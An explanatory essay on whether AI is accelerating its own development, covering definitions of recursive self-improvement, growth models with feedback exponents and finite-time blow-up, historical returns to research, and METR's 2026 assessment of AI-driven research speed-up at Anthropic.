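| Case | What the AI changed | What people had fixed | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oh's meta-network | A learning rule | The search method and the form of the rule | 1 |
| AlphaEvolve | Code and a chip circuit | The problems and how to score them | 1 |
| Anthropic's training-code task | The speed of a small training program | The program and the goal | 1 |
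| Darwin Gödel Machine | Its own tools and instructions | The language model, the tests and the archive's rules | 2, and a narrow form of 5 |
| A-Evolve-Training | Training data, training methods and the search plan | The starting code, the main rules and the target | 2, and part of 3 |

The levels describe different abilities, which a system doesn't have to acquire in order. The agents in Kirgis's experiment could choose their methods and gather data, the freedoms of the second and third levels, but they used these freedoms badly and were not improving themselves. The Darwin Gödel Machine did a little of what belongs to the fifth level without doing the third or fourth.

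In his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, Dean Ball makes a simpler distinction between weak and strong recursion. In weak recursion, a technology is an important input to making more and better versions of itself. For example, railways carried the materials for new railways, and programmers use software to write software. In strong recursion, a technology plans and carries out the development of its successor on its own, which Ball says has never happened. Ball works at OpenAI, one of the companies whose practices he is judging, but says his views are his own.

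By this standard, every loop described here is weak at most, because people chose the goal and supplied the computers. A study by METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, found faster progress at Anthropic on "well-specified tasks". Ball applies the same reasoning to this finding and suspects that people usually do the specifying. Anthropic also says "We are not there yet" about AI that develops its successor on its own.

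Yampolskiy used "strong" and "weak" differently in 2015. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that he called self-improvement "strong" when a system also gets better at improving itself, and "weak" when it improves within a fixed method. The Darwin Gödel Machine partly fits his strong form, because the agent that makes the changes also changes. It is weak in Ball's sense, because people started it and decided what it should get better at. A system could therefore become better at improving itself and still work only on goals that people set.

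Ball's category of weak recursion is also very broad. It includes both railways, which carry rails but don't design them, and AI, which now writes much of the code for its successors and chooses some of the experiments. Ball expects that weak recursion could make AI progress faster than ever before, so progress could accelerate rapidly without strong recursion.

Peter Bentley, a computer scientist at University College London, calls the idea of AI producing better and better AI by itself "nonsense" in Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?*, because a system would also have to improve its hardware and test itself thoroughly in the real world. This is a good objection to AI improving itself without people, but a company can supply the hardware and the testing while AI does more of the rest. In the same article, Kayla Blomquist of the University of Oxford expects people to hand over responsibility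 gradually in this way, and nobody may be able to say which model was the last that people built.

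## When does self-reinforcing growth speed up, and when does it fade?

AI can do a growing share of AI research without making progress accelerate. It depends on how much faster the technology improves once it is already better, and one equation covers the main possibilities:

dA/dt = kA^p

A is whatever is growing, such as the efficiency of AI's learning methods. dA/dt is the speed at which it grows, and k is a constant that sets the overall pace. The growth exponent, p, determines how strongly the speed depends on the level already reached. When A doubles, the speed rises by 41% if p is 0.5, by 100% if p is 1, and by 183% if p is 1.5. With k = 1 and A = 1 at the start, A develops like this:

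| p | A at t = 1 | A at t = 1.9 | Time taken by the first three doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 3.8 | 0.83, 1.17, 1.66 |
| 1 | 2.72 | 6.7 | 0.69, 0.69, 0.69 |
| 1.5 | 4 | 400 | 0.59, 0.41, 0.29 |

All three cases have feedback, because a larger A always grows faster, but each doubling is quicker than the last only when p is above 1. To double, A has to grow by its own size, at a speed proportional to A^p. The time needed is therefore proportional to A^(1−p), so each doubling takes 2^(1−p) times as long as the one before. That factor is 1.41 for p = 0.5, 1 for p = 1, and 0.71 for p = 1.5.

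In the last case, each doubling takes 0.707 times as long as the one before, so the doubling times add up to a finite total, 0.586/(1 − 0.707) = 2. A therefore exceeds any given number before t = 2. Moravec (2003) showed in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* that the same happens for any exponent even slightly above 1. If p = 1 + 1/n, A becomes infinite at t = n, so with an exponent of 1.01 it becomes infinite only at t = 100.

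Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, compares such results to the infinities in the equations of gravity, which show where the theory fails but don't make it useless elsewhere. An equation with p = 1.5 could describe growth from 1 to 400 well and fail soon afterwards.

### A real snowball

A rolling snowball, a common metaphor for self-reinforcing progress, is an example of growth that fades. In an idealised calculation, the ball stays round and each full turn covers it in a layer of snow of constant thickness h. A ball of radius R travels 2πR per turn, so its radius grows by h/(2πR) per metre rolled. This rate falls as the ball gets bigger, and in the long run the radius is proportional to the square root of the distance. The mass is proportional to R³, so it grows as distance to the power 1.5.

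The mass gained per metre is the surface area, proportional to R², times the gain in radius, proportional to 1/R. It is therefore proportional to R, which is proportional to the cube root of the mass, so p = 1/3.

Suppose the ball starts with a radius of 5 centimetres, which grows by 1 centimetre per turn. The radius is about 19 centimetres after 10 metres and 57 centimetres after 100 metres. The next metre adds three times as much snow at the 100-metre mark as at the 10-metre mark, so the growth does reinforce itself. But that metre increases the mass by 14% at 10 metres and by only 1.5% at 100 metres. Even if the ball speeds up steadily down a slope, so that distance grows as the square of time, the mass grows as the cube of time. This is equivalent to p = 2/3, which is still below 1.

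### Research done by AI

To estimate p for research, economists often start from a model of technological growth that Charles Jones published in 1995. In the notation of Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, its central equation is

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

For AI research, A can stand for algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability. L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant for how productive each researcher is. λ measures how much extra labour helps. It is at most 1 because researchers can duplicate each other's work, so twice as many usually achieve less than twice as much. β measures how fast new ideas become harder to find.

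Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate:

(dA/dt)/A = δL^λ / A^β

If the number of researchers stays fixed, the top of this fraction stays the same while the bottom grows, so progress slows. Ord explains that Jones attributed the exponential growth of technology to an exponentially growing population, which technology had made possible. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence for this kind of slowdown from a 2020 study by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, which found that steady progress in industries from agriculture to semiconductors required more and more research effort.

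AI could change this by making research labour grow along with the technology. If AI does all the research, the amount of labour depends on how much computing power, C, is available for it, and on how efficiently the AI uses that power. Then L = CA, and the equation becomes

dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

With C fixed, this is the growth equation again, with k = δC^λ and p = 1 + λ − β. The exponent exceeds 1 exactly when λ is greater than β, which means that the returns to research, r = λ/β, exceed 1. (Ord writes r for the exponent called p here. Both have their threshold at 1, but otherwise the numbers differ.)

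Take λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, so that r = 1.5 and p = 1.2. When efficiency doubles, AI labour doubles too. The top of the fraction rises by a factor of 2^0.6, or 1.52, and the bottom by 2^0.4, or 1.32. The percentage growth rate therefore rises by about 15%, and each doubling takes 13% less time than the last. The table compares this with other invented cases, in all of which the first doubling takes a year:

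| Who does the research | λ | β | r | p | Time to a 32-fold gain | Time to a 1,024-fold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 3.9 years | 5.8 years |
| AI | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 5 years | 10 years |
| AI | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.8 | 6.7 years | 20.2 years |
| A fixed number of people | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 9.4 years | 46.9 years |

In the first case, A would become infinite after 7.7 years. The last case has the same λ and β, but progress slows despite r = 1.5 because better AI doesn't lead to more research labour.

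The returns to research, r, can also be understood as a loop gain. In steady growth, each doubling of research labour comes with r doublings of efficiency. If AI does the research, those efficiency doublings provide r doublings of labour, which lead to r² further doublings of efficiency, and so on.

In this model, AI becomes more plentiful but not smarter, because higher efficiency only provides more AI labour from the same computers. Ord calls the result a "labour explosion" and considers it something of a lower bound, since AI could also work on making itself more intelligent. But the model may overestimate growth in other ways. It assumes that AI can do every part of the research, and it leaves out the computing power needed for experiments, which may not grow as fast as the supply of AI labour.

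### Adding up several loops

Cunningham and colleagues generalise the condition to include such complications. They use elasticities. The elasticity of an output to an input is the percentage by which the output changes when the input rises by 1% and everything else stays the same. They multiply the elasticities of all the links in a loop to find its strength, then add up the strengths of the loops. If a 1% rise in A speeds up the improvement of A by more than 1% in total, the acceleration sustains itself.

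The Jones model with AI researchers contains two loops. Suppose λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4. In the first loop, a 1% rise in efficiency directly makes further improvement 0.6% faster, because 1 − β = 0.6. This is the absolute speed of improvement; the percentage growth rate falls unless something else contributes. In the second loop, the same rise provides 1% more AI labour, which makes improvement another 0.6% faster, because λ = 0.6. Adding the strengths of the two loops gives p = 1.2.

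Now suppose people still do part of the work, so that 1% more AI labour adds only 0.5% to the total research effort. The second loop becomes 1 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 and the total falls to 0.9, so progress fades. The elasticities along a loop multiply, so one low elasticity weakens the whole loop.

A loop through the economy could make up the difference. Better AI brings in more revenue, which pays for more computing power, which makes the next AI better. When computing power grows as well as efficiency, the sum changes slightly. The direct loop of 0.6 leaves a gap of 0.4 to the threshold of 1, and the AI research loop fills 0.3/0.4 = 0.75 of that gap. If 1% better AI raises revenue and spending on computing power by 0.3%, and 1% more computing power makes AI 1% better, the economic loop adds another 0.3, bringing the total to 1.05, just above the threshold. But Cunningham and colleagues expect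 large economic loops to be slower than those within AI research, because new revenue first has to turn into chips and data centres. They roughly estimate that the AI research loop alone is currently too weak for self-sustaining acceleration.

Elasticities can also change as AI improves. Cunningham and colleagues think it very likely that AI will help more with some parts of model training than with others, and they expect this to cause "growth spurts". Suppose training a model takes 100 hours, 50 for each of two steps, and AI can only speed up the second. At first, doubling the speed of that step saves 25 hours. Once AI has made it 100 times as fast, training takes 50.5 hours, and another doubling saves only 15 minutes. Progress can therefore speed up early on and later stall, unless AI also starts to speed up the first step.

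### Faster than exponential without reaching infinity

In the growth equation, everything faster than exponential leads to infinity in finite time. Ord shows that this is a peculiarity of using a power of A. Other formulas produce growth that keeps accelerating but never becomes infinite. One of Moravec's examples is

dA/dt = A(1 + log A)

where log is the natural logarithm. Starting from A = 1, this gives about 5.6 at t = 1 and 295 at t = 1.9, compared with 4 and 400 for p = 1.5. The two curves look alike up to that point. At t = 2 the curve for p = 1.5 becomes infinite, while Moravec's is at about 595. At t = 3 it reaches roughly 190 million, still finite. Its doubling times go on shrinking forever, but they shrink too slowly for their total to be finite.

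Ord gives an example of how such a formula could arise. Let A be the number of AI researchers, and suppose they share results, so that each becomes slightly more productive as their number grows. If each researcher's productivity rises with the logarithm of A, the total speed is proportional to A log A. Ray Kurzweil, who popularised the idea of a technological "singularity", made a similar argument in a 2003 exchange with Moravec and the writer Vernor Vinge. He considered this formula more plausible than a power above 1, since a finite world can hardly produce infinite knowledge.

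In continuous equations, this kind of growth is a narrow special case, and slightly stronger diminishing returns would rule it out. Ord argues that it becomes the normal case once we account for the time each round of improvement takes.

### Why the length of each round matters

A continuous equation assumes that an improvement starts contributing to the next one immediately. In practice, an AI that has found a better training method has to wait until a new model has been trained with it. Ord therefore treats the loop as a series of separate rounds. The nth round takes a generation time Tₙ and adds a gain ΔAₙ. He proves that A reaches infinity in finite time if and only if

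- the generation times T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … add up to a finite total, and
- the gains ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … add up without limit.

If the generation times have no finite total, only a finite number of rounds fit into any finite period, and each adds a finite amount, so A stays finite. If the gains have a finite total, A can't exceed its starting value plus that total, however many rounds there are. If the generation times have a finite total but the gains don't, infinitely many rounds fit into a finite period, and A grows beyond any limit within it.

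Even if each generation takes less time than the last, an endless series of them may not fit into a finite time. Generations of 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 years and so on take 2 years in total, but generations of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 years and so on have no finite total. This is because the third and fourth generations in the second series together take more than half a year, as do the next four, the eight after that, and so on.

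Ord illustrates the theorem with an idea from Solomonoff's *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985). Suppose AI researchers run on computers and work on making computers faster. If the first doubling of speed takes 2 years, they then work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes 1 year, the one after that takes half a year, and so on. The speed is 2 times the original after 2 years, 4 times after 3 years and 8 times after 3.5 years, and becomes infinite after 4 years.

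Solomonoff's own calculation assumed that computing power per dollar, which was doubling about every four years, would double at a rate proportional to the number of computer scientists, human and artificial. It began at the point when buying AI equal to the entire human computer-science community would cost $100 million. Spending that sum every year would lead to infinite growth after 4.62 years, spending a tenth of it after 11.11 years, and spending a hundredth after 21.51 years. Spending 100 times less makes the wait less than five times as long, because most of the growth comes from the falling price of computing power. Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations would stop being valid before then, but he still thought a hundredfold expansion very likely within about 11 years at $10 million a year.

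If every generation takes the same amount of time, A can't become infinite in a finite time, however large the gain per generation. Suppose each generation takes a year and squares A, so that A goes from 2 to 4, 16, 256 and 65,536. The average doubling time falls from a year to 6 months, 3 months and 6 weeks, much as in Solomonoff's example, but A is still finite after any number of years because it is squared only once a year. Measuring shrinking doubling times is therefore no substitute for measuring generation times. If the generation times are instead 1, 1/2, 1/4 years and so on, adding just 1 to A in each generation is enough for it to exceed any number within two years.

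Ord estimates that a generation of improvement in AI research takes decades for a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines, months for a better way of training models on text, and seconds for a change to an agent's harness. But the fastest loops improve only a small part of what makes AI good at research. An agent that keeps rewriting its harness while its language model stays the same will probably run out of useful changes. Ord thinks it very unlikely that all the necessary steps can become arbitrarily short.

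Suppose that in Solomonoff's example no doubling can take less than a month. The first five doublings take 3 years and 10½ months and make the computers 32 times as fast. From then on growth is only exponential, with speed doubling 12 times a year, or increasing by a factor of 4,096. Ord stresses that ruling out infinity doesn't make the process safe or manageable. Even if AI only made research ten times as fast, without any further acceleration, a decade of progress would take a year.

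### How the measure changes the curve

Whether growth counts as exponential depends partly on the scale. A chess program that gains 200 Elo points every year improves linearly in rating, but its odds of beating a fixed opponent roughly triple every year, which is exponential growth, because Elo ratings are logarithmic. AlphaGo Zero gained 330 or so points in the last 19 days of its long run, which raised its odds of beating a fixed opponent almost sevenfold, even though its rating seemed to have reached a plateau.

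The same problem affects models of technology. In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (1999) assumed that every equal step in knowledge multiplies computer speed by the same factor. If a fixed number of people add to knowledge at a steady rate, the same progress is then linear when measured by knowledge and exponential when measured by computer speed.

Ord finds that if A becomes infinite at a certain time, so does its logarithm, because the logarithm of a quantity that grows without limit also grows without limit. Switching between odds and ratings therefore doesn't change whether the measure becomes infinite in a finite time. But growth that is faster than exponential on one scale can be slower than exponential on the other.

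Other changes of scale can remove an infinity altogether. Suppose a system makes an error in 10% of its steps, and this rate falls by 2 percentage points a year. The average number of steps per error is 10 at the start, 12.5 after one year, 16.7 after two, 25 after three, 50 after four and infinite after five. This series follows the growth equation exactly, with p = 2. Measured as an error rate, however, the same progress is a steady fall to zero, and the system may still be unable to do anything outside this one kind of task.

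This matters for one of the most widely used measures of AI progress. The time horizon published by METR is the length of task, in the time it takes skilled people, that a model can complete half the time. Ord compares it to the average time between failures. An infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task in METR's test, however long they were. A model could achieve that and still lack creativity or the ability to learn from few examples. So even if time horizons were heading for infinity, this would not show an intelligence explosion. (METR's current tasks take people 16 hours at most, so it can't reliably measure horizons longer than that anyway.)

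Algorithmic efficiency has a similar weakness. More efficient models would help little with tasks that nobody knows how to train a model to do, such as those whose results can't be reliably checked. Cunningham and colleagues likewise distinguish abilities that help improve AI from those useful in the wider economy, and show that the first can accelerate without the second.

Their condition for acceleration, at least in efficiency, doesn't depend on the scale used to measure AI capability. If we square a capability score, a small gain in efficiency raises the new score by twice the percentage as it raised the old one. But each percent of the new score corresponds to half as much extra research effort, so the product of these two effects stays the same.

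### What a finite record can show

Ord's theorem concerns what happens after infinitely many rounds, so no finite series of measurements can show whether its conditions hold. An exponent above 1 over several years is evidence for explosive growth and one below 1 is evidence against it, but the exponent may later fall, or rise if AI finds a way around whatever is holding growth back. Even a steadily rising growth rate doesn't guarantee explosive growth. If a measure of AI capability grew by 10% in the first month, 20% in the second, 30% in the third and so on, it would rise about 310-fold in a year, but it would never reach infinity even if the pattern continued.

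The history of human population shows that a curve can fit past data very well and still mislead. In 1960, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot calculated in *Doomsday* that the number of people would approach infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026 if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years. *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* by Willms reports that they used 24 population estimates and found an exponent of about 2. There was a plausible loop behind this growth, since more people have more ideas, and better technology can feed more people. The economist Michael Kremer later put this loop into a model. Time reported that von Foerster didn't really expect an infinite population.

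The loop weakened soon afterwards. Alexander (2019), in *1960*, dates the slowdown in population growth to the 1960s, and Sandberg writes that population no longer fitted the curve after 1970. But the slowdown took decades to become obvious in the total population. Willms points out that in 1994 there were still more people than the equation had predicted. The population is now about 8 billion, a month before the predicted doomsday.

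The original data did not determine the date. *End of the world in 2026?* shows that a curve reaching infinity around 2100 also fits the historical figures reasonably well. In *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*, Yakovenko used newer estimates going back to 10,000 BCE and found that this type of growth began only around 1700. Before that, population grew exponentially at first and then somewhat faster than that.

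There is a similar disagreement about economic history. In David Roodman's equation, world output reaches infinity at a particular date. Sandberg describes an analysis by the economist Robin Hanson that instead fits world output over the last two million years to three exponential periods, corresponding roughly to hunting, farming and industry. Output doubled every 224,000 years in the first period, every 909 years in the second and every 6.3 years in the third. On this reading, growth accelerated in rare jumps between periods of steady growth. A new jump is possible, but output is not heading for infinity at any particular date.

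AI researchers have far less data than this. Ord recommends looking at the exponent, whether it is rising or falling, and how quickly and how far the generation time can shrink.

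## How strong is the loop in AI research today?

Researchers can't measure the growth exponent for AI research directly, because computing power, staff and money have all grown along with AI's contribution. They have tried two indirect approaches. Some measure the parts of the loop, such as how much a better model helps AI researchers, and multiply them together. Others look at how fast a company's models improve and work out how much of that pace AI explains. So far, estimates from the first approach put the loop below the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration. Using the second, researchers have found that the pace of progress at one leading company has roughly doubled, probably mostly because of AI.

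### Returns to research in the past

If AI did all the research, the returns to research, r, would decide whether progress accelerated. As long as progress is steady, we can calculate r from two growth rates:

r = (growth rate of algorithmic efficiency) / (growth rate of research effort)

Research effort combines people, computing power for experiments and computing power for AI assistants, each weighted by its share of spending. If efficiency and effort both triple every year, r is 1. If efficiency triples while effort doubles, r is ln 3/ln 2, or about 1.6.

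Ege Erdil and colleagues (2024) and Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson (2025) estimated such returns from the history of software and AI. Cunningham and colleagues report that in both studies, progress would not accelerate without the additional loop through AI labour.

The value of r for language models is very uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues collect several estimates of how fast algorithms improve, and cite others showing that the staff of leading AI companies grows two- to threefold a year. If total research effort grew at the same rate as staff, r would be as follows:

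| What the estimate covers | Yearly gain in efficiency | r if effort doubles yearly | r if effort triples yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of small models | 1.5-fold | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Pretraining of the largest models | 2.5-fold | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| Pretraining, older estimate | 3-fold | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| All stages of training, lower estimate | 3.5-fold | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| All stages of training, higher estimate | 10-fold | 3.3 | 2.1 |

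Pretraining is the first stage, in which a model learns from a large body of text. The results range from 0.4 to 3.3, so we can't tell from them whether the true value is above or below 1.

The inputs are weak too. Researchers can't observe algorithmic progress directly, so they attribute to it whatever improvement computing power doesn't explain. Estimates of the computing power behind new models have been unreliable since 2024. A company's total headcount includes salespeople and lawyers as well as researchers. The first two rows also suggest that new methods help large models more than small ones. Some of the measured progress may therefore depend on computing power continuing to grow, in which case r would overstate what AI researchers could achieve with a fixed number of computers.

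### A threshold of 15% and an estimate of 9%

The loop also depends on how much better algorithms improve the models, and on how much better models help research. Cunningham and colleagues measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration then becomes

r × x × 6.5 > 1

Here x is the proportional increase in research effort that comes from one more ECI point. The 6.5 is the number of points a model gains when algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor of e, about 2.72. It comes from comparing the scores of models trained with different amounts of computing power, assuming that doubling efficiency helps as much as doubling computing power. They set r to 1 because efficiency, staff and computing power for experiments had all roughly tripled every year. So x has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%.

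Doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 ECI points. If each point adds 15% to research effort, that effort doubles, and with r = 1 this eventually doubles efficiency again. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet this condition if switching to Opus 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

Their estimate of the actual gain starts with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding agent, Claude Code. Studies at the time had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In a survey that Anthropic published in April 2026 alongside Claude Mythos Preview, staff reported that AI made them about four times as productive. Spread evenly over 16 points, a fourfold gain is a factor of 4^(1/16) per point, or 9%. At that rate, a doubling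 of efficiency leads to a further gain of 48% in the next round and 25% in the one after. The gains keep shrinking, but together they turn the original doubling into an almost fivefold improvement.

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests well-informed employees would put the gain nearer to 1.5 times. Researchers' labour is also only one input to research. By one estimate, salaries make up about a third of the cost of training models, and if labour made up the same share of research effort, making it four times as productive would raise the total by only about 60%.

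Another way to estimate x is from the cost of running AI assistants. Older data on AI performance suggest that one more ECI point is equivalent to 16 to 35% more AI labour. If AI labour made up 10% of research spending (an invented figure, because companies don't publish the real one), a point would add 1.5 to 3% to total effort.

| Assumption | Extra research effort per ECI point | Loop gain |
|---|---|---|
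| Fourfold productivity, as staff reported | 9% | 0.56 |
| The same, but labour is a third of research effort | 3% | 0.19 |
| 1.5-fold productivity | 2.5% | 0.16 |
| AI labour is 10% of research spending | 1.5–3% | 0.10–0.20 |
| Needed for self-sustaining acceleration | 15% | 1 |

The lower estimates are consistent with the best-known sceptical essay on the subject, *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026). Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist, argues that the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times as strong as it is today to sustain itself.

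However, all the productivity figures are averages over more than a year, and acceleration depends on the latest gains. Suppose AI made researchers 1.5 times as productive after the first 12 points and four times as productive after all 16. The average would still be 9% per point, but each of the last 4 points would have added about 28%, well above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect to be growing, and point out that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power spent on running coding assistants had grown 100-fold in six months, which suggests that the assistants had become much more useful.

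That growth also weakens the assumption that r is 1. If total research effort is now growing much faster than threefold a year, algorithms would also have to improve much faster for r to stay at 1.

### How much do AI researchers gain from AI?

These estimates depend heavily on self-reports, which have known biases. METR (2026) surveyed technical workers about their use of AI around March 2026, and according to Cunningham and colleagues, the workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. METR considers surveys useful but flawed, mainly because people can't answer complicated numerical questions accurately.

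Deciding what to count is difficult because faster work isn't always more useful. An engineer who makes ten charts in the time one used to take is ten times as fast at making charts, but the research barely benefits if the other nine are of little use. METR therefore asked separately about speed and about the value of the work. In May 2026, it also criticised a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report for problems including its sample size, wording and coarse answer options. It concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk (METR, 2026).

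Controlled trials don't rely on people's impressions, but they have become harder to run. In a 2025 trial by Joel Becker and colleagues at METR, AI tools made experienced software developers less productive. METR then tried to measure the effect of newer tools, but many more developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. The people who benefit most are probably the most likely to refuse, so METR (2026) thinks the trial underestimates the gain. METR also couldn't reliably measure the time spent by developers who ran several AI agents at once. It believes that AI helped developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data very weak evidence for the size of the increase.

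Anthropic's code output is a less subjective measure. Between April and June 2026, its contributors added eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, applied several standard economic models to this figure, and all of them implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output. This estimate assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's conclusion, and only Claude has checked his mathematics.

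Even a correct figure for how much AI speeds up individuals would not measure how much it speeds up a company. Suppose a research project takes ten days: four of programming, four of waiting for experiments to finish, and two of deciding what to do next. If AI makes the programming 12 times as fast, the project still takes over six days. Research is then only about 1.6 times as fast, though the researchers may feel that their own work has changed completely.

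Anthropic has also tried to measure how much of the work AI does, and presented its R&D Automation Index in September 2026. On this index, the share of AI research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. The share also doesn't translate directly into speed. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the whole would be only 1.35 times as fast. Still, AI's role is evidently growing quickly. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes an extrapolation in which Claude would lead Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027.

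### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The most detailed evidence so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. Between 12 August and 29 October, METR examined internal data on model training, computing power, test scores, staff numbers and spending on AI agents. It also conducted about 15 interviews with key staff. Anthropic withheld a small amount of information it considered too sensitive.

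Using Anthropic's version of the ECI, METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

Unreleased models matter a lot for this result. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR had data on three of them, Models 2, 3 and 4, which finished training between July and October 2026. An earlier Anthropic estimate, without the newest models, was 1.7 times. thezvi points out that, using only the public models, one could argue that Mythos brought a one-off jump and that progress otherwise continued at its old pace. The later models make that explanation much less plausible.

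METR's overall judgement is more cautious than the confidence interval. It thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

A doubling is more surprising than it sounds, because much of AI's progress comes from computing power. The computing power used for training grew about 4.5-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency about threefold, which together had the same effect as a 13.5-fold annual increase in computing power. To raise ECI scores 1.9 times as fast, the combined increase would have to be about 140-fold. If computing power still grew only 4.5-fold, algorithms would have to improve about 31-fold a year. These are industry-wide figures and may not fit Anthropic, but they show why METR had thought that such an acceleration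 would probably require a remarkable increase in other inputs. They are also a reason to ask whether the scores exaggerate the improvement.

### How much of the speed-up came from AI?

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, did not cause the acceleration, although training compute was still growing. Luisa Rodriguez of the 80,000 Hours podcast says in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that a wave of hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but can't explain why it has lasted. METR itself thinks that causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025.

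METR's best guess for October 2026 is that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, though Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that this number is highly uncertain. If it means 80% of the extra pace, and progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, then AI contributes 0.72 of the additional 0.9. Without AI, the pace would be about 1.2 times the old one. AI would therefore be making Anthropic's progress about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise be, a large effect but smaller than the full 1.9-fold speedup.

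Staff gave much higher estimates of their own gains. In interviews and informal polls on the company's messaging system, users of the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and individual productivity gains don't translate directly into the same gain for the company.

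In the calculation by Cunningham and colleagues, a 12-fold gain over 16 ECI points would put the loop almost exactly at the threshold. The newest model is more than 16 points ahead, so the result would be lower even if people's answers were accurate. The recent doubling in those answers could matter more. If the company's research effort had also doubled between Mythos 5 and the newest model, the loop would be above the threshold as long as the two models were less than 4.5 points apart. But the doubling in answers is far from proof that research effort doubled.

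People still do much of the important work. METR learned that AI speeds up Anthropic's research mainly by assisting people, although it saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role. In a reply published in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says METR's view is that AI can't yet independently make the most important contributions to training a model. The loop can evidently be strong enough to matter before AI can make those contributions.

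METR found no sign that a shortage of ideas, computing power or data would seriously hold Anthropic back over the following 12 months. It has little confidence in this conclusion, however, because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment.

### What the assessment leaves uncertain

The scores mainly measure progress on tasks whose results are easy to check. As in training with automatic verifiers, AI may improve much faster on these tasks than on choosing a research question or judging an unclear result. METR may also have overestimated the acceleration if Anthropic's progress was unusually slow between 2023 and 2025, the comparison period. However, some growth rates seem to have risen further recently, and the scores have sometimes understated the growth in real-world effects.

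Outsiders can check little of this. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The agreement allowed METR to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and say whether they affected METR's conclusions. METR says the public has to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal. Even with the full data, researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret much of it.

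McCandlish accepts that the redactions make the work harder to check, but says the details are commercially sensitive and would show competitors how to speed up too. He agrees with many of METR's conclusions but says it is hard to tell exactly how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. The company planned to publish its own analysis within weeks.

METR also compared its findings with Anthropic's public risk report from August. In that report, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI-driven acceleration. KSL's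 *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring."

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, goes further in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). She concludes from the published findings that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. In a stock-market filing from the same week, Anthropic said only that it "may imminently meet" it.

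### The sceptics' case

Naam published his essay five weeks before METR's assessment. He accepts that AI already helps to improve AI and expects rapid progress, but he sees no sign of a runaway process. He argues that the gains in research are much smaller than the impressive figures for AI's contribution, and that real research is harder than benchmarks. In his view, keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources, and better AI may be needed just to stop progress from slowing.

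METR's finding is evidence against the claim that nothing has accelerated, but much weaker evidence against the claim about resources. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but companies also use computing power for experiments and for running AI assistants. OpenAI's 100-fold increase suggests how fast this use can grow. If Anthropic doubled its pace by running vastly more assistants, the loop still works, but each dollar produces less progress than the doubling suggests.

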